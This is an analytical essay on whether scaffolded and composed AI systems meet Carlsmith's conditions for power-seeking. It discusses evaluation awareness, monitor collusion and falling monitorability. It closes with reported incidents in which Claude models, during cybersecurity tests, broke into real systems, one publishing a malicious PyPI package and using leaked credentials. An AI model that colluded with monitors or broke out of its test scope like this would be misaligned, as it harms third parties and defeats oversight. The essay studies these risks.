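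A network made only of domain-limited models is much less likely to meet the definition of strategic awareness. Models of demand, prices and fraud cannot represent the system being switched off. Models of electricity grids, company law and human behaviour might together contain the relevant facts, and the definition does not rule out awareness shared across components. But some component would have to send each model the right query and combine the outputs, which is a fairly general ability.

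### Evidence on what models know, and on limiting it

Researchers have mostly measured a related property called situational awareness. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) defines it as knowing facts about oneself, drawing inferences about one's situation and acting on that knowledge. A model could understand how governments fall without knowing that it is a model in a test. Carlsmith's strategic awareness involves some of both kinds of knowledge, because another of his sample questions is what would happen "if I tried to stop humans from turning me off".

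The same survey describes the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark that tests models with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories of task. It also describes a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained models on a description of a test, without examples of how to answer it, and found that the models could then pass. This suggests that a model can act on facts it absorbed in training even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

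Other studies examine whether models can tell a test from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognized alignment tests from their transcripts and often identified their exact purpose. During an information-retrieval task, an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, reasoned without prompting that it was being tested. The survey *AI Awareness* (2025) concludes that frontier models accurately distinguish being evaluated from serving users.

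A stricter review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), instead judged situational awareness "weakly implausible", because the study with the strongest methods found evidence against it and the two positive studies couldn't separate self-knowledge from memorised text. The review covered 19 studies of eight properties. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full scope and produced results that would hold in real use. Stricter scoring changed the judgement on situational awareness to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

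The reviews disagree partly because they address different questions. *AI Awareness* reports what models can do on the tests, while Uuk and colleagues ask whether success on the tests shows what researchers think it shows. Their approach is more careful, but their verdict changes with the scoring, so it shouldn't carry much weight. Their review also covers only models available up to mid-2025, which they describe as a generation behind the frontier, so it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

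Memorisation matters less in a composed system because every prompt from the scaffold can include which computer the model runs on, which accounts it controls and who can stop it. Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding new observations into a system with no built-in situational awareness could help to create that awareness. A test of the model alone may therefore understate the information it will have about its position once it runs inside the scaffold.

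*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more situational awareness over time. Frontier models already have some information about themselves, such as who developed them, their knowledge cutoff and their lack of persistent memory. If getting better at reasoning in general also makes a model better at reasoning about itself, it will infer more from the same information. The argument depends largely on whether the improvement transfers in this way. Practice at working out what other people know probably would transfer, but practice at chess problems might not.

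The obvious way to limit strategic awareness is to keep the relevant knowledge out of the training data. Carlsmith thinks that training on large amounts of internet text is poorly suited to this, and that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important facts from harmless-looking data. Bengio and colleagues are more hopeful about systems trained on limited data for one task, or distilled from a general model into a narrow one. They say developers already build medical and autonomous driving systems this way. They argue for this approach but don't test it, and they expect it to reduce the risks of agency without eliminating them.

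Filtering training data is less reliable when models are combined, because a developer filters the data of one model at a time. A planner trained only on shop records could get the missing knowledge from a specialist with web access or from any general language model whose answers it can read. To keep a network strategically unaware, its builders would have to limit every component and data source that can affect which plan it chooses.

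### Planning that controls behaviour

Carlsmith's 2025 essay breaks the older conditions into four "agency prerequisites" for an AI to go rogue, meaning to seek power in problematic ways that nobody intended. The AI must be able to search over plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out. This planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand. It must then behave coherently enough to follow through on the plan it chose. Finally, its search must include a plan that involves going rogue.

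A scaffold can supply much of the first prerequisite. It can prompt a model for ten plans, prompt it again to predict what each would lead to, and pass the best one to the tools. The model still has to write sensible plans and make reasonable forecasts, but it doesn't have to do both at once or store the results.

A scaffold is best at making planning drive behaviour. A language model may be able to plan without using a plan to choose its own words, which is why the business-plan writer fails the test. In the loop, the scaffold treats those words as instructions, so the written plan controls what the shop does, even though the model still doesn't plan what it writes.

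Coherent execution also depends partly on engineering. People often fail to carry out their plans. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. A model without memory would fail more often. A scaffold can store the plan, insert it into every prompt, mark completed steps and reject actions that aren't part of the plan. The scaffold can't guarantee coherence, because the model may misread the plan or depart from it within a step.

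The search for rogue options depends much more on the models. A scaffold can widen the search by prompting for unusual ideas or adding tools, but a component must contain the information that, for example, copying itself to another server is possible and useful. A scaffold can narrow the search more easily. In the modular executive, a programmer could delete certain kinds of plan before they reach the earnings module.

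A search might leave out a rogue plan for two different reasons. An honest employee may never have thought of embezzling money and would reject the idea at once if someone suggested it. A sociopath may not have noticed that robbing an elderly neighbour would be easy and profitable. Carlsmith worries more about relying on the second case, because safety then depends on the AI continuing to make a mistake by its own standards.

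An inspector can find out which case applies to the modular executive by writing a rogue plan by hand, such as bribing a regulator and concealing it, and feeding it to the modules that evaluate plans. If the plan scores well on earnings and passes the legal and ethical check, the company has been relying on the generator not producing such plans. This test is much harder to run on an integrated agent, which may propose and evaluate plans in a single pass through one model.

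Carlsmith believes that existing agents already plan, act on their plans and follow through on them, at least weakly. He finds it harder to evaluate whether they consider rogue options when they search for plans. His two prerequisites about motivation are that the AI cares about some outcome in the world, and that it does so over a period long enough for new power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers but wouldn't have time. A scaffold can also supply the longer period. Each call to the model may last a few seconds, while an instruction such as "increase sales" stays in a file for a year.

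### Other tests of agency

Some other tests for agents use different criteria from Carlsmith's. Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree: intelligence (having knowledge and being able to reason with it), affordances (the actions available to a system), and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers of losing control, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers.

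Their own proposal is "Scientist AI", which would only estimate how likely an answer is to be true. They concede that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and having external software carry out the answers. Each pillar would then come from a different source, with the Scientist AI providing the intelligence, the software the affordances, and the user the goal.

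The AI Agent Index also uses graded properties. In the first edition, Casper and colleagues looked for systems that can reach a goal without precise instructions, affect the world with little human mediation, act as if in pursuit of an objective and plan over the long term. They applied these criteria to whole systems and left out bare language models. In the second edition, Staufer and colleagues also grade autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. They require at least level 2, where the user and the agent plan and work together, and exclude products that work in only one domain.

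The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a more permissive test, under which a system is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as trying to achieve an objective. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x risk*, a forum post about Carlsmith's argument, compares instrumentalist views like this one with realist views, which require a system to really have the relevant internal states. Carlsmith's predictive standard for planning is close to the instrumentalist side. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a formal test of whether an observer can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a decision problem it is solving. The test does not depend on how the machine came to exist, and even a machine with no outputs can pass.

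In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test based on cause and effect. They say agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that fits a pipe will stop the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and if it goes left, 0.30. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this. The mouse is an agent if it switches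 to going left, but if it keeps going right, its earlier choice was only lucky.

None of these researchers classified the five shop designs, so the entries below come from applying their definitions. The agentic planning column uses Carlsmith's condition.

| Test system | Agentic planning | Three pillars | Agent Index properties | Intentional stance | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
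| Plan-writing model alone | No | High intelligence, some goal-directedness, few affordances | No | Sometimes useful | Not by itself |
| Tool-using loop | Yes | All three | Yes | Useful | Yes |
| Fixed pipeline | No | All three, but weakly | Direct impact only | Rarely useful | Not by itself |
| Orchestrated network | Yes | All three | Yes, unless limited to one domain | Useful | Yes, as one agent or several |
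| Human-directed pipeline | Only with the person | Mainly intelligence | No | Only with the person | Only with the person |

All five tests give the same result for the tool-using loop, and the causal test provides the most interesting reason. The model's weights are frozen, so training can't change its behaviour while it runs the shop. The loop still adapts, because if advertisements stop bringing in customers, the scaffold passes the poor sales figures to the model, and the next step is likely to be different.

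The tests classify the plan-writing model differently because they use different criteria. Carlsmith's condition depends on why the model wrote what it did. The first edition of the Index excludes it because it is a bare model, regardless of what happens inside it. Someone taking the intentional stance may find it useful to say that the model is trying to be helpful, particularly after training that rewards helpful answers. The three pillars give a mixed result because such training supplies some goal-directedness, but the model can still only write.

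Whether the causal test identifies an agent depends on whether the system includes the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the frozen system generally doesn't. A language model is harder to classify because it can respond to new information in its prompt. If told that advertising no longer works, it will usually write a different plan. By itself, this shows only that the model tracks what would help the reader, not that it adjusts to what its own text will cause.

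The tests give different results for the fixed pipeline because it acts without planning. Its stock rule is a goal in a very weak sense, its predictors contain a little knowledge, and its ordering code can spend money, so all three pillars are weakly present. Carlsmith's condition still excludes the pipeline because no part of the pipeline compares possible actions by their consequences. The intentional stance adds little, since reading the code predicts the next order better than attributing desires to the pipeline does. If the supplier stopped delivering, the pipeline would keep ordering until a programmer intervened, so by itself it fails the causal test.

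Autonomy levels can make this kind of system look more agentic than it is. Staufer and colleagues found that some business platforms operate at levels 3 to 5 once a user has built a workflow, which then runs automatically whenever an email arrives or a database changes. They use "autonomy" to mean only automation without a person in the loop, so a fixed sequence of steps can be highly autonomous in their sense and involve no planning.

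For the orchestrated network, the main disagreement is about generality. The second edition of the Index requires an agent to handle general-purpose tasks, so a network that can only run online shops would not qualify. Carlsmith's condition has no such requirement, and AlphaGo meets it even though it only plays Go. A network could therefore be too narrow for the Index and still count as a planner. It could also be strategically aware if its orchestrator were a general language model.

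The causal test also raises the question of how many agents the network contains. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar design called actor-critic, in which a critic predicts the reward from each possible action and an actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. Their method identifies two agents, an actor that aims for a high rating and a critic that aims for accurate predictions. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, which is wrong in any practical sense. A less detailed model that merges the two into one agent gives the right answer.

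The modular executive has much the same structure, with the earnings module as critic and the plan generator as actor. An analyst who looks at the parts separately finds one that forecasts and one that tries to score well on the forecasts, and might miss that the whole system is trying to make money. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of detail may affect whether their method finds an agent. Their method also merges agents that share an objective, which they regard as a mistake when a person and a robot are working together. But when an orchestrator and specialists share one goal, treating them as a single agent may be more useful.

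For the human-directed pipeline, the tests differ mainly in whether they treat the person as part of the system. The specialists may contain a lot of knowledge, but the shopkeeper supplies the goal and decides what to do with each output. The arrangement plans, adapts and makes sense as an attempt to run a shop only if the shopkeeper is counted as part of it. The Index's classification is the most definite, because software whose user directs every step is at level 1, below the threshold for inclusion.

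That answer can change without any new component. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, operates at levels 1 to 3 while a user is designing an agent and at level 5 once automatic triggers run it. By default, the user must approve actions, but they can turn this requirement off. If the shopkeeper also turned off approval and let an orchestrator choose the next step, the specialists would be part of a general agent by all five tests, or by four if the orchestrator could only run shops.

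## How much capability composition adds

A network that plans and models the effects of gaining power, but does every task slightly worse than a competent clerk, lacks advanced capability and so falls outside Carlsmith's estimate. Combining parts can bring a system up to the capability threshold only if the whole outperforms its best part, and sometimes the only improvement is that the whole is cheaper.

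Engineers have measured large gains from combining components, but nearly always in systems built around general language models. A strict narrow-only rule would exclude those models, so gains measured in systems that use them are weak evidence of how much composition would add under the rule.

### One model in different scaffolds

The clearest measurements of what a scaffold adds come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which several teams have run the same model inside different software. The benchmark consists of puzzle games on a coloured grid, with no stated rules or goals. A score of 100% means completing every level in about the same number of actions as a human baseline, or fewer.

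The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports scores from two setups. Its standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction). The adapter adds no second model and no information about the games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model reached this score only with the adapter. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

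ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the previous version's best scores were 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. The gap was largest at low reasoning effort, where the adapter raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces an earlier model's poor results to lost memory. The standard setup discarded private reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

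With the two memory settings, this scaffold arguably restored capability rather than adding it, since OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning. That explanation is less convincing for Schema, which makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan inside it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, with which GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the same public games. NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30% alone to 100% inside its AVO agent system.

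All these systems contain general models. The benchmark is also a poor proxy for Carlsmith's threshold, because it compares machines with members of the public playing games with fixed rules. But the results show that testing a model in a bare setup can badly understate what the same model does in a product.

### Repeated attempts and selection

Schema's scores also depended on second tries. Zeng and colleagues ran every game once, used a stronger model or more reasoning to rerun those that scored below 80, and kept the higher score.

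Retrying is the simplest way to get more from a model. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-q)^n$. A model that solves a problem one time in ten would have about an 88% chance of solving it at least once in twenty attempts.

Retrying also requires a way to pick out the successful attempt. In Schema's case the benchmark's score did this, but a shopkeeper comparing twenty business plans has no such score. Gravara and colleagues describe two usual substitutes, voting and a scoring component. Voting fails on the problem above if the model's wrong answers tend to agree, because the right answer appears only about twice in twenty attempts. Retrying therefore adds most when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Among Carlsmith's examples of powerful tasks, this is truer of hacking than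 of persuasion, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in worked.

Nothing in the arithmetic requires a general model. A narrow generator with a good narrow scorer gains in the same way, within its subject.

### Errors over many steps

Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate. Suppose a system must get all 100 steps of a task right, and it gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%.

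Splitting the task into 100 separate calls doesn't in itself change the chance of getting every step right, which is the product of the steps' success rates. It can help indirectly, because a model that sees only one step has less to confuse it, and because outputs can be checked between steps. Suppose a checker catches nine errors in ten, never rejects a correct answer, and triggers another attempt whenever it finds a fault. The error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of finishing all 100 steps correctly rises to about 90%.

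Voting can do better still. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analyse a rule under which a system keeps sampling answers to a step until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes. With an accuracy of 99%, the odds in favour of the correct answer are 99 to 1 after a single vote. They become $99^2$ to 1 (9,801 to 1) when the rule requires a lead of two, and each further vote of lead multiplies them by 99 again. For accuracy $p$ per vote and $s$ steps, the chance of a perfect run is

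$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

The formula assumes that votes are independent and that the correct answer has only one wrong alternative. The last column of the table drops independence, under the assumption that about half of the errors are mistakes every copy of the model makes on the same step.

| Lead required | 100 steps, independent errors | 1 million steps, independent errors | 100 steps, half of errors shared |
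|---|---|---|---|
| One vote (no checking) | 37% | Almost 0% | 37% |
| Two votes | 99% | Almost 0% | 60% |
| Three votes | 99.99% | 36% | 61% |
| Four votes | Over 99.99% | 99% | 61% |

Voting takes few calls when the copies' errors are independent. A lead of two votes needs about 204 calls for the 100 steps, and the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But no amount of voting raises the last column above 61%, because voting can't correct a mistake that all the copies make. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If a model gives the right answer to one step only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a lead of two picks the right answer 31% of the time and a lead of four only 16%.

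Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require $2^{20}-1$ moves, just over a million. Leading models of 2025, working alone and without tools, could manage five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. The team's system, MAKER, made a separate call to a small general model, gpt-4.1-mini, for each vote on each move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and the overall strategy. MAKER accepted a move once it led by three votes, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted because the team thought these were signs of confusion. It completed the twenty-disk puzzle without an error.

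In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two runs never failed on the same step. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than if errors were independent, unless the system discarded suspicious answers. One step needed 18 rounds of voting.

The result is strong evidence that models can carry out a plan, but weak evidence that they can devise one. People supplied the strategy in every prompt, and a short conventional program could have made all the moves. Meyerson and colleagues say they set out to test whether models can follow a plan, and they leave finding one to future work. A preliminary version, in which agents also divide up the task, gave promising results on multiplying large numbers. Each agent in MAKER had an extremely narrow job, but all were copies of one general model.

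Mathematics has a better checker than voting, because a proof checker is a conventional program that tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules and doesn't share a language model's blind spots. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff finished in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

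These projects come closest to showing a composed system above Carlsmith's threshold, if formal mathematics counts as the kind of research that brings power. How much the teamwork contributed is less clear, because human proofs already existed and mathematicians had divided them into lemmas that agents could take on separately. Thirty agents working for 11 days do 330 agent-days of work, so part of the gain may be speed. In Anthropic's project, the agents were general models and the narrow part was the checker. Axiom specialises in mathematics, but agents that can follow and repair thousands of pages of published argument are also well beyond narrow predictors.

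### Tools and routing

A tool can do things that a model does unreliably or not at all, such as exact arithmetic or looking up this morning's prices. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of tools separately from the effect of calling other models, using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines. The basic tools were web search, local document search and a code interpreter. The other models included coding and mathematics specialists and general models such as GPT-5. Scores are percentages.

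| Model in charge | No tools | Basic tools | Basic tools and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small general model | 3.2 | 4.7 | 30.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 21.2 |
| Orchestrator-8B, trained to delegate | Not tested | Not tested | 37.1 |

Basic tools raised GPT-5's score by almost 12 points and Qwen3-8B's by only 1.5. A search engine is of little use to a model that can't work out what to search for. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, went further on ARC-AGI-3 by writing its own tools. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote narrow programs for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of guards.

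Qwen3-8B performed far better when it could call other models, largely because it passed much of the work to GPT-5. GPT-5 performed worse with the same option because it delegated too much to the weaker GPT-5-mini. A system that routes work between models can therefore perform worse than its best component.

Su and colleagues trained Orchestrator-8B, starting from Qwen3-8B, to avoid both habits. They used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, low cost, speed and use of the tools users preferred. It beat GPT-5 with basic tools by two points and cost about 9 cents a question, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5 (averaged over this exam and a second benchmark). When they replaced its models with a set that lacked GPT-5, its score dropped to 22.0. Claude Opus 4.1, probably the strongest model in the new set, had scored 19.8 with basic tools. So in both cases the trained orchestrator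 scored about two points above the best model it could call, and most of the system's ability came from that model.

These models are from 2025, and later orchestrators may add more capability. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the orchestrator and freezes the models that carry out its instructions. A network trained this way can improve without any change to its specialists.

Developers often use routing to save money. Gravara and colleagues found that a small Llama model solved 78% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the rest needed models costing up to a hundred times more per question. Across their three case studies, composed systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of a single large model's accuracy, and cut delays by up to 60% and costs by up to 71%. These savings are useful, but they don't get a system past a threshold that its best component couldn't reach.

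### What aggregation can add in theory

In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) ask when combining answers from copies of one model yields something that no prompt could get from a single copy. They represent an answer as a list of quantities, such as the numbers of theoretical papers, experimental papers and invented references in a bibliography. Constraints limit which mixtures the model can produce, and prompts can steer it only through coarser features, such as the general topic.

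They prove that aggregation helps only if it does at least one of three things, which invented bibliographies can illustrate:

- Feasibility expansion produces an answer outside the model's limits. Suppose a model can't list nine real references without inventing a tenth. If two copies each do this and the system keeps only references that appear on both lists, eight real ones and no inventions might remain.
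- Support expansion combines answers that each cover part of what the designer wants. One copy lists theory, another lists experiments, and the merged list has both, even if no available prompt would have produced both.
- Binding set contraction combines extremes. If prompts can only push the model to four theoretical papers for each experimental one, or the reverse, merging the two lists gives an even balance.

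An operation that does none of these adds no capability, however crude the prompts are. Doing one of them doesn't guarantee a gain, but the paper derives stricter versions of them that do guarantee one.

Feasibility expansion matters most for a capability threshold, because the other two can succeed by producing answers that a single copy could already give but no prompt could elicit. In this mathematical model, adding answers together never achieves feasibility expansion, because the sum of two permitted answers is also permitted. The system has to remove or correct material, as it does when it compares the two lists. That comparison fails if both copies invent the same reference, which is another case of correlated errors. The theory covers identical copies, and its small accompanying demonstration uses general GPT models.

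Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, argue that a system of specialists can learn a broad range of tasks from far less data than a single model. They start from the curse of dimensionality, the fact that the data needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. They assume that a single model's error shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/D}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $D$ is the dimension of the whole input space. A router with $K$ specialists has an error of roughly $K N^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the most complex single task and is much smaller than $D$.

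For example, with ten tasks, $D = 20$, $d = 4$, and constant factors ignored, the single model's error on 100 million examples is about 0.40 and the specialists' is 0.10. With only 10,000 examples, the specialists' error is 1.0 and the single model's is 0.63. In this theoretical model, the specialists therefore do better only when there is enough data.

It also depends on strong assumptions. The tasks must separate cleanly, each specialist must learn its own task, and the router must send almost every input to the right specialist. The analysis also leaves out a single model's ability to discover simpler structure in the data, which is much of what large neural networks are good at. In the paper's second argument, one model must compromise between tasks whose best parameter settings differ. This is less of a problem for a very large network, which may have settings that suit many tasks at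 once. Liao and colleagues extend the analysis from routers to networks of agents, but the comparison still favours specialists largely because it assumes that the hard work of dividing the world into tasks is already done.

### Systems made only of narrow parts

The argument by Liao and colleagues is the theory most relevant to a narrow-only rule, since the components it describes could all be narrow. The experimental evidence is thin, because none of these experiments produced a broadly capable agent without a general model inside it. The closest case is object detection, one of the three applications that Gravara and colleagues studied. Composition made that narrow task cheaper but didn't make the system broader.

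Modest components have done well on ARC-AGI-3, but this isn't a counterexample, because small language models aren't narrow. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that the prize went to Tufa Labs for a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python. The model could write a program for a game it had never seen, which is a fairly general skill. Tufa Labs later won the full contest with a score of 72.56%, Faisal reports, and all the winning systems can run offline.

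In the experiment by Su and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gained far less from narrow tools than from other models. The comparison is imperfect because the added models included both specialists and generalists, and Qwen3-8B is itself a general model.

The main difficulty for a system made only of narrow parts is deciding what those parts should do. People wrote the strategy in MAKER, a language model chose the tools in *ToolOrchestra*, and the theory of specialists assumed an almost perfect router. A programmer could fix the system's structure in advance, as in the shop's pipeline, but then the system couldn't easily handle a task the programmer didn't foresee.

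This limits breadth much more than it limits strength. AlphaGo's narrow parts were enough to beat the best human players at Go, and Carlsmith's threshold doesn't require breadth. A fixed assembly of narrow tools for finding and exploiting software flaws could conceivably cross that threshold without being able to do anything else. Researchers could test breadth directly by replacing every general model in an orchestrated network, including the orchestrator, with narrow ones and running both versions on the same wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

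## Whether composed systems are as dangerous as integrated agents

A composed system that passes the capability threshold, makes plans and understands power is an APS system, so Carlsmith's estimate covers it, but it may not be as dangerous as an integrated agent. The estimate multiplies a series of probabilities, and the later ones concern whether an APS system's objectives go wrong, whether it then seeks power, and whether people fail to stop it. How a system is built could affect all three.

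Carlsmith classifies a trading program that misjudges a stock and loses money as incompetent rather than misaligned, since it was trying to make money. He concentrates on power-seeking because other failures are easier to contain. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. A composed system could meet every condition for being an agent and still fail mostly through incompetence, as the trading program does.

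### Bounded services and separate roles

In Drexler's 2019 account, AI services do bounded tasks. A translation service receives a document, translates it and stops, so it has no later goal that extra power could help it reach. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* applies similar thinking to large projects that combine human guidance with AI planning. He proposes separating roles such as exploring plans, making strategic decisions, managing the work, doing it and auditing it. A planning model in one of these roles gets its goal from a prompt, and the next prompt can give it a different one, whereas a goal-driven agent may resist a change to its goal.

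Separate roles also lower the standard that each component has to meet. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned only if no physically possible input would cause misaligned behavior. The shop's price predictor, which receives sales figures and returns a number, doesn't have to meet that standard. Some strange message might make it behave badly, but customers can't send it messages, and the worst it can do is set a bad price.

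Critics can object that simple services may be unable to do the hard parts of research or strategy, and that a service able to do them may be intelligent enough to raise all the original worries about an integrated agent. Drexler accepts that a very capable model could fill any or all of the roles, so his case depends on the restrictions around each role rather than on the components being weak. The shop's orchestrated network lacks some of those restrictions, because its orchestrator explores plans, chooses between them and manages the work.

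A component may also have objectives that nobody put in its prompt. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith gives the example of a model that interprets harmlessness as minimising harm even in the distant future, although its designers never intended this. Such a model could have a very long-term objective even during a ten-second task. Starting a new episode would clear its memory but not remove the objective, which comes from its training.

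### Incentives to seek power

A misaligned component might still have good reasons to do its job. Carlsmith's essay includes conditions about incentives as well as planning and motivation. An AI goes rogue only if it prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option. This depends on how much it wants the power it would gain, how it regards the actions needed to gain it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be with behaving well. An employee deciding whether to hack the company's payment system faces the same kind of choice.

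A simplified version with invented numbers shows why separate components could matter. If an AI values success at $S$, failure at $F$ and its best honest option at $N$, it prefers to go rogue only when its chance of success $p$ is high enough:

$$p > \frac{N-F}{S-F}$$

With $S = 100$, $F = -20$ and $N = 10$, trying is the AI's better option only if its chance of success is above 25%. At 40%, it will try. An independent checker that cuts the chance to 20% makes honest work the better option without changing the AI's objectives.

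The checker might collude, however. Carlsmith describes a monitor that recognises another AI's power-seeking and approves it anyway. In the example, collusion would raise the chance of success back to 40%, but two AIs that want different things would have to split the gains. If success is then worth only 50 to each, the chance they need rises to 43%, so the plot is no longer worthwhile. Two copies of one model that want the same outcome wouldn't need to split the gains, so a 40% chance would be enough for them.

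This protection weakens as the AI becomes more powerful. Carlsmith points out that a superintelligent AI able to take over easily, by many routes, could largely ignore the downsides of failure. It would only have to prefer a successful takeover to its honest option.

### Keeping people in the process

When a system is built from separate modules, a person can check one module's output before the next receives it. Carlsmith thinks such checks could be useful, but like Branwen he expects people to drop them under pressure for speed. Suppose the shop's network takes 60 steps to launch a product, each step takes the software five seconds, and a person needs two minutes to approve it. The launch takes 125 minutes. Removing the approvals would save 120 minutes, while making the software ten times faster would save four and a half.

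The shopkeeper could instead approve only the steps that commit a lot of money or give the software new access. Three approvals would add just six minutes. But someone has to know in advance which steps matter, and the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude to help with an attack by splitting it into small tasks that looked legitimate.

### Readable goals and plans

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that the architecture of language agents makes their behaviour predictable, an argument that applies directly to the tool-using loop. The paper defines a language agent as a system that repeatedly calls a language model for various mental tasks and pursues goals written in ordinary language and stored where people can read them. An owner can read the goal, edit it, and look at the plan before the agent acts. In an integrated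 agent that learned its goal through trial and error, the goal exists only in the weights and may differ from the one the designer wanted.

The stored text describes the agent's goal and also affects its behavior, because the next call to the model uses it. For example, changing "increase sales" to "clear the old stock" changes what the shop does.

The argument becomes weaker as models do more of their reasoning within each call. If a model needs twenty calls to form a plan, most of the plan passes through text that people can read, but if it needs only one, the scaffold may store only the conclusion. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that models are moving in this direction. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and that models increasingly solve hard problems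 without visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

A readable goal can also be incomplete. An instruction to find a secret file doesn't specify which computers the agent may break into.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three in July, and a longer assessment added the fourth in September. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve secret text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration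 error had left them connected. Each run used a single model instance and lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Mythos 5 learned that a user at its simulated target would periodically install a Python package that didn't exist yet. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. Eventually it found a free email service that worked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. The model used credentials leaked by one of these companies to enter that company's database.

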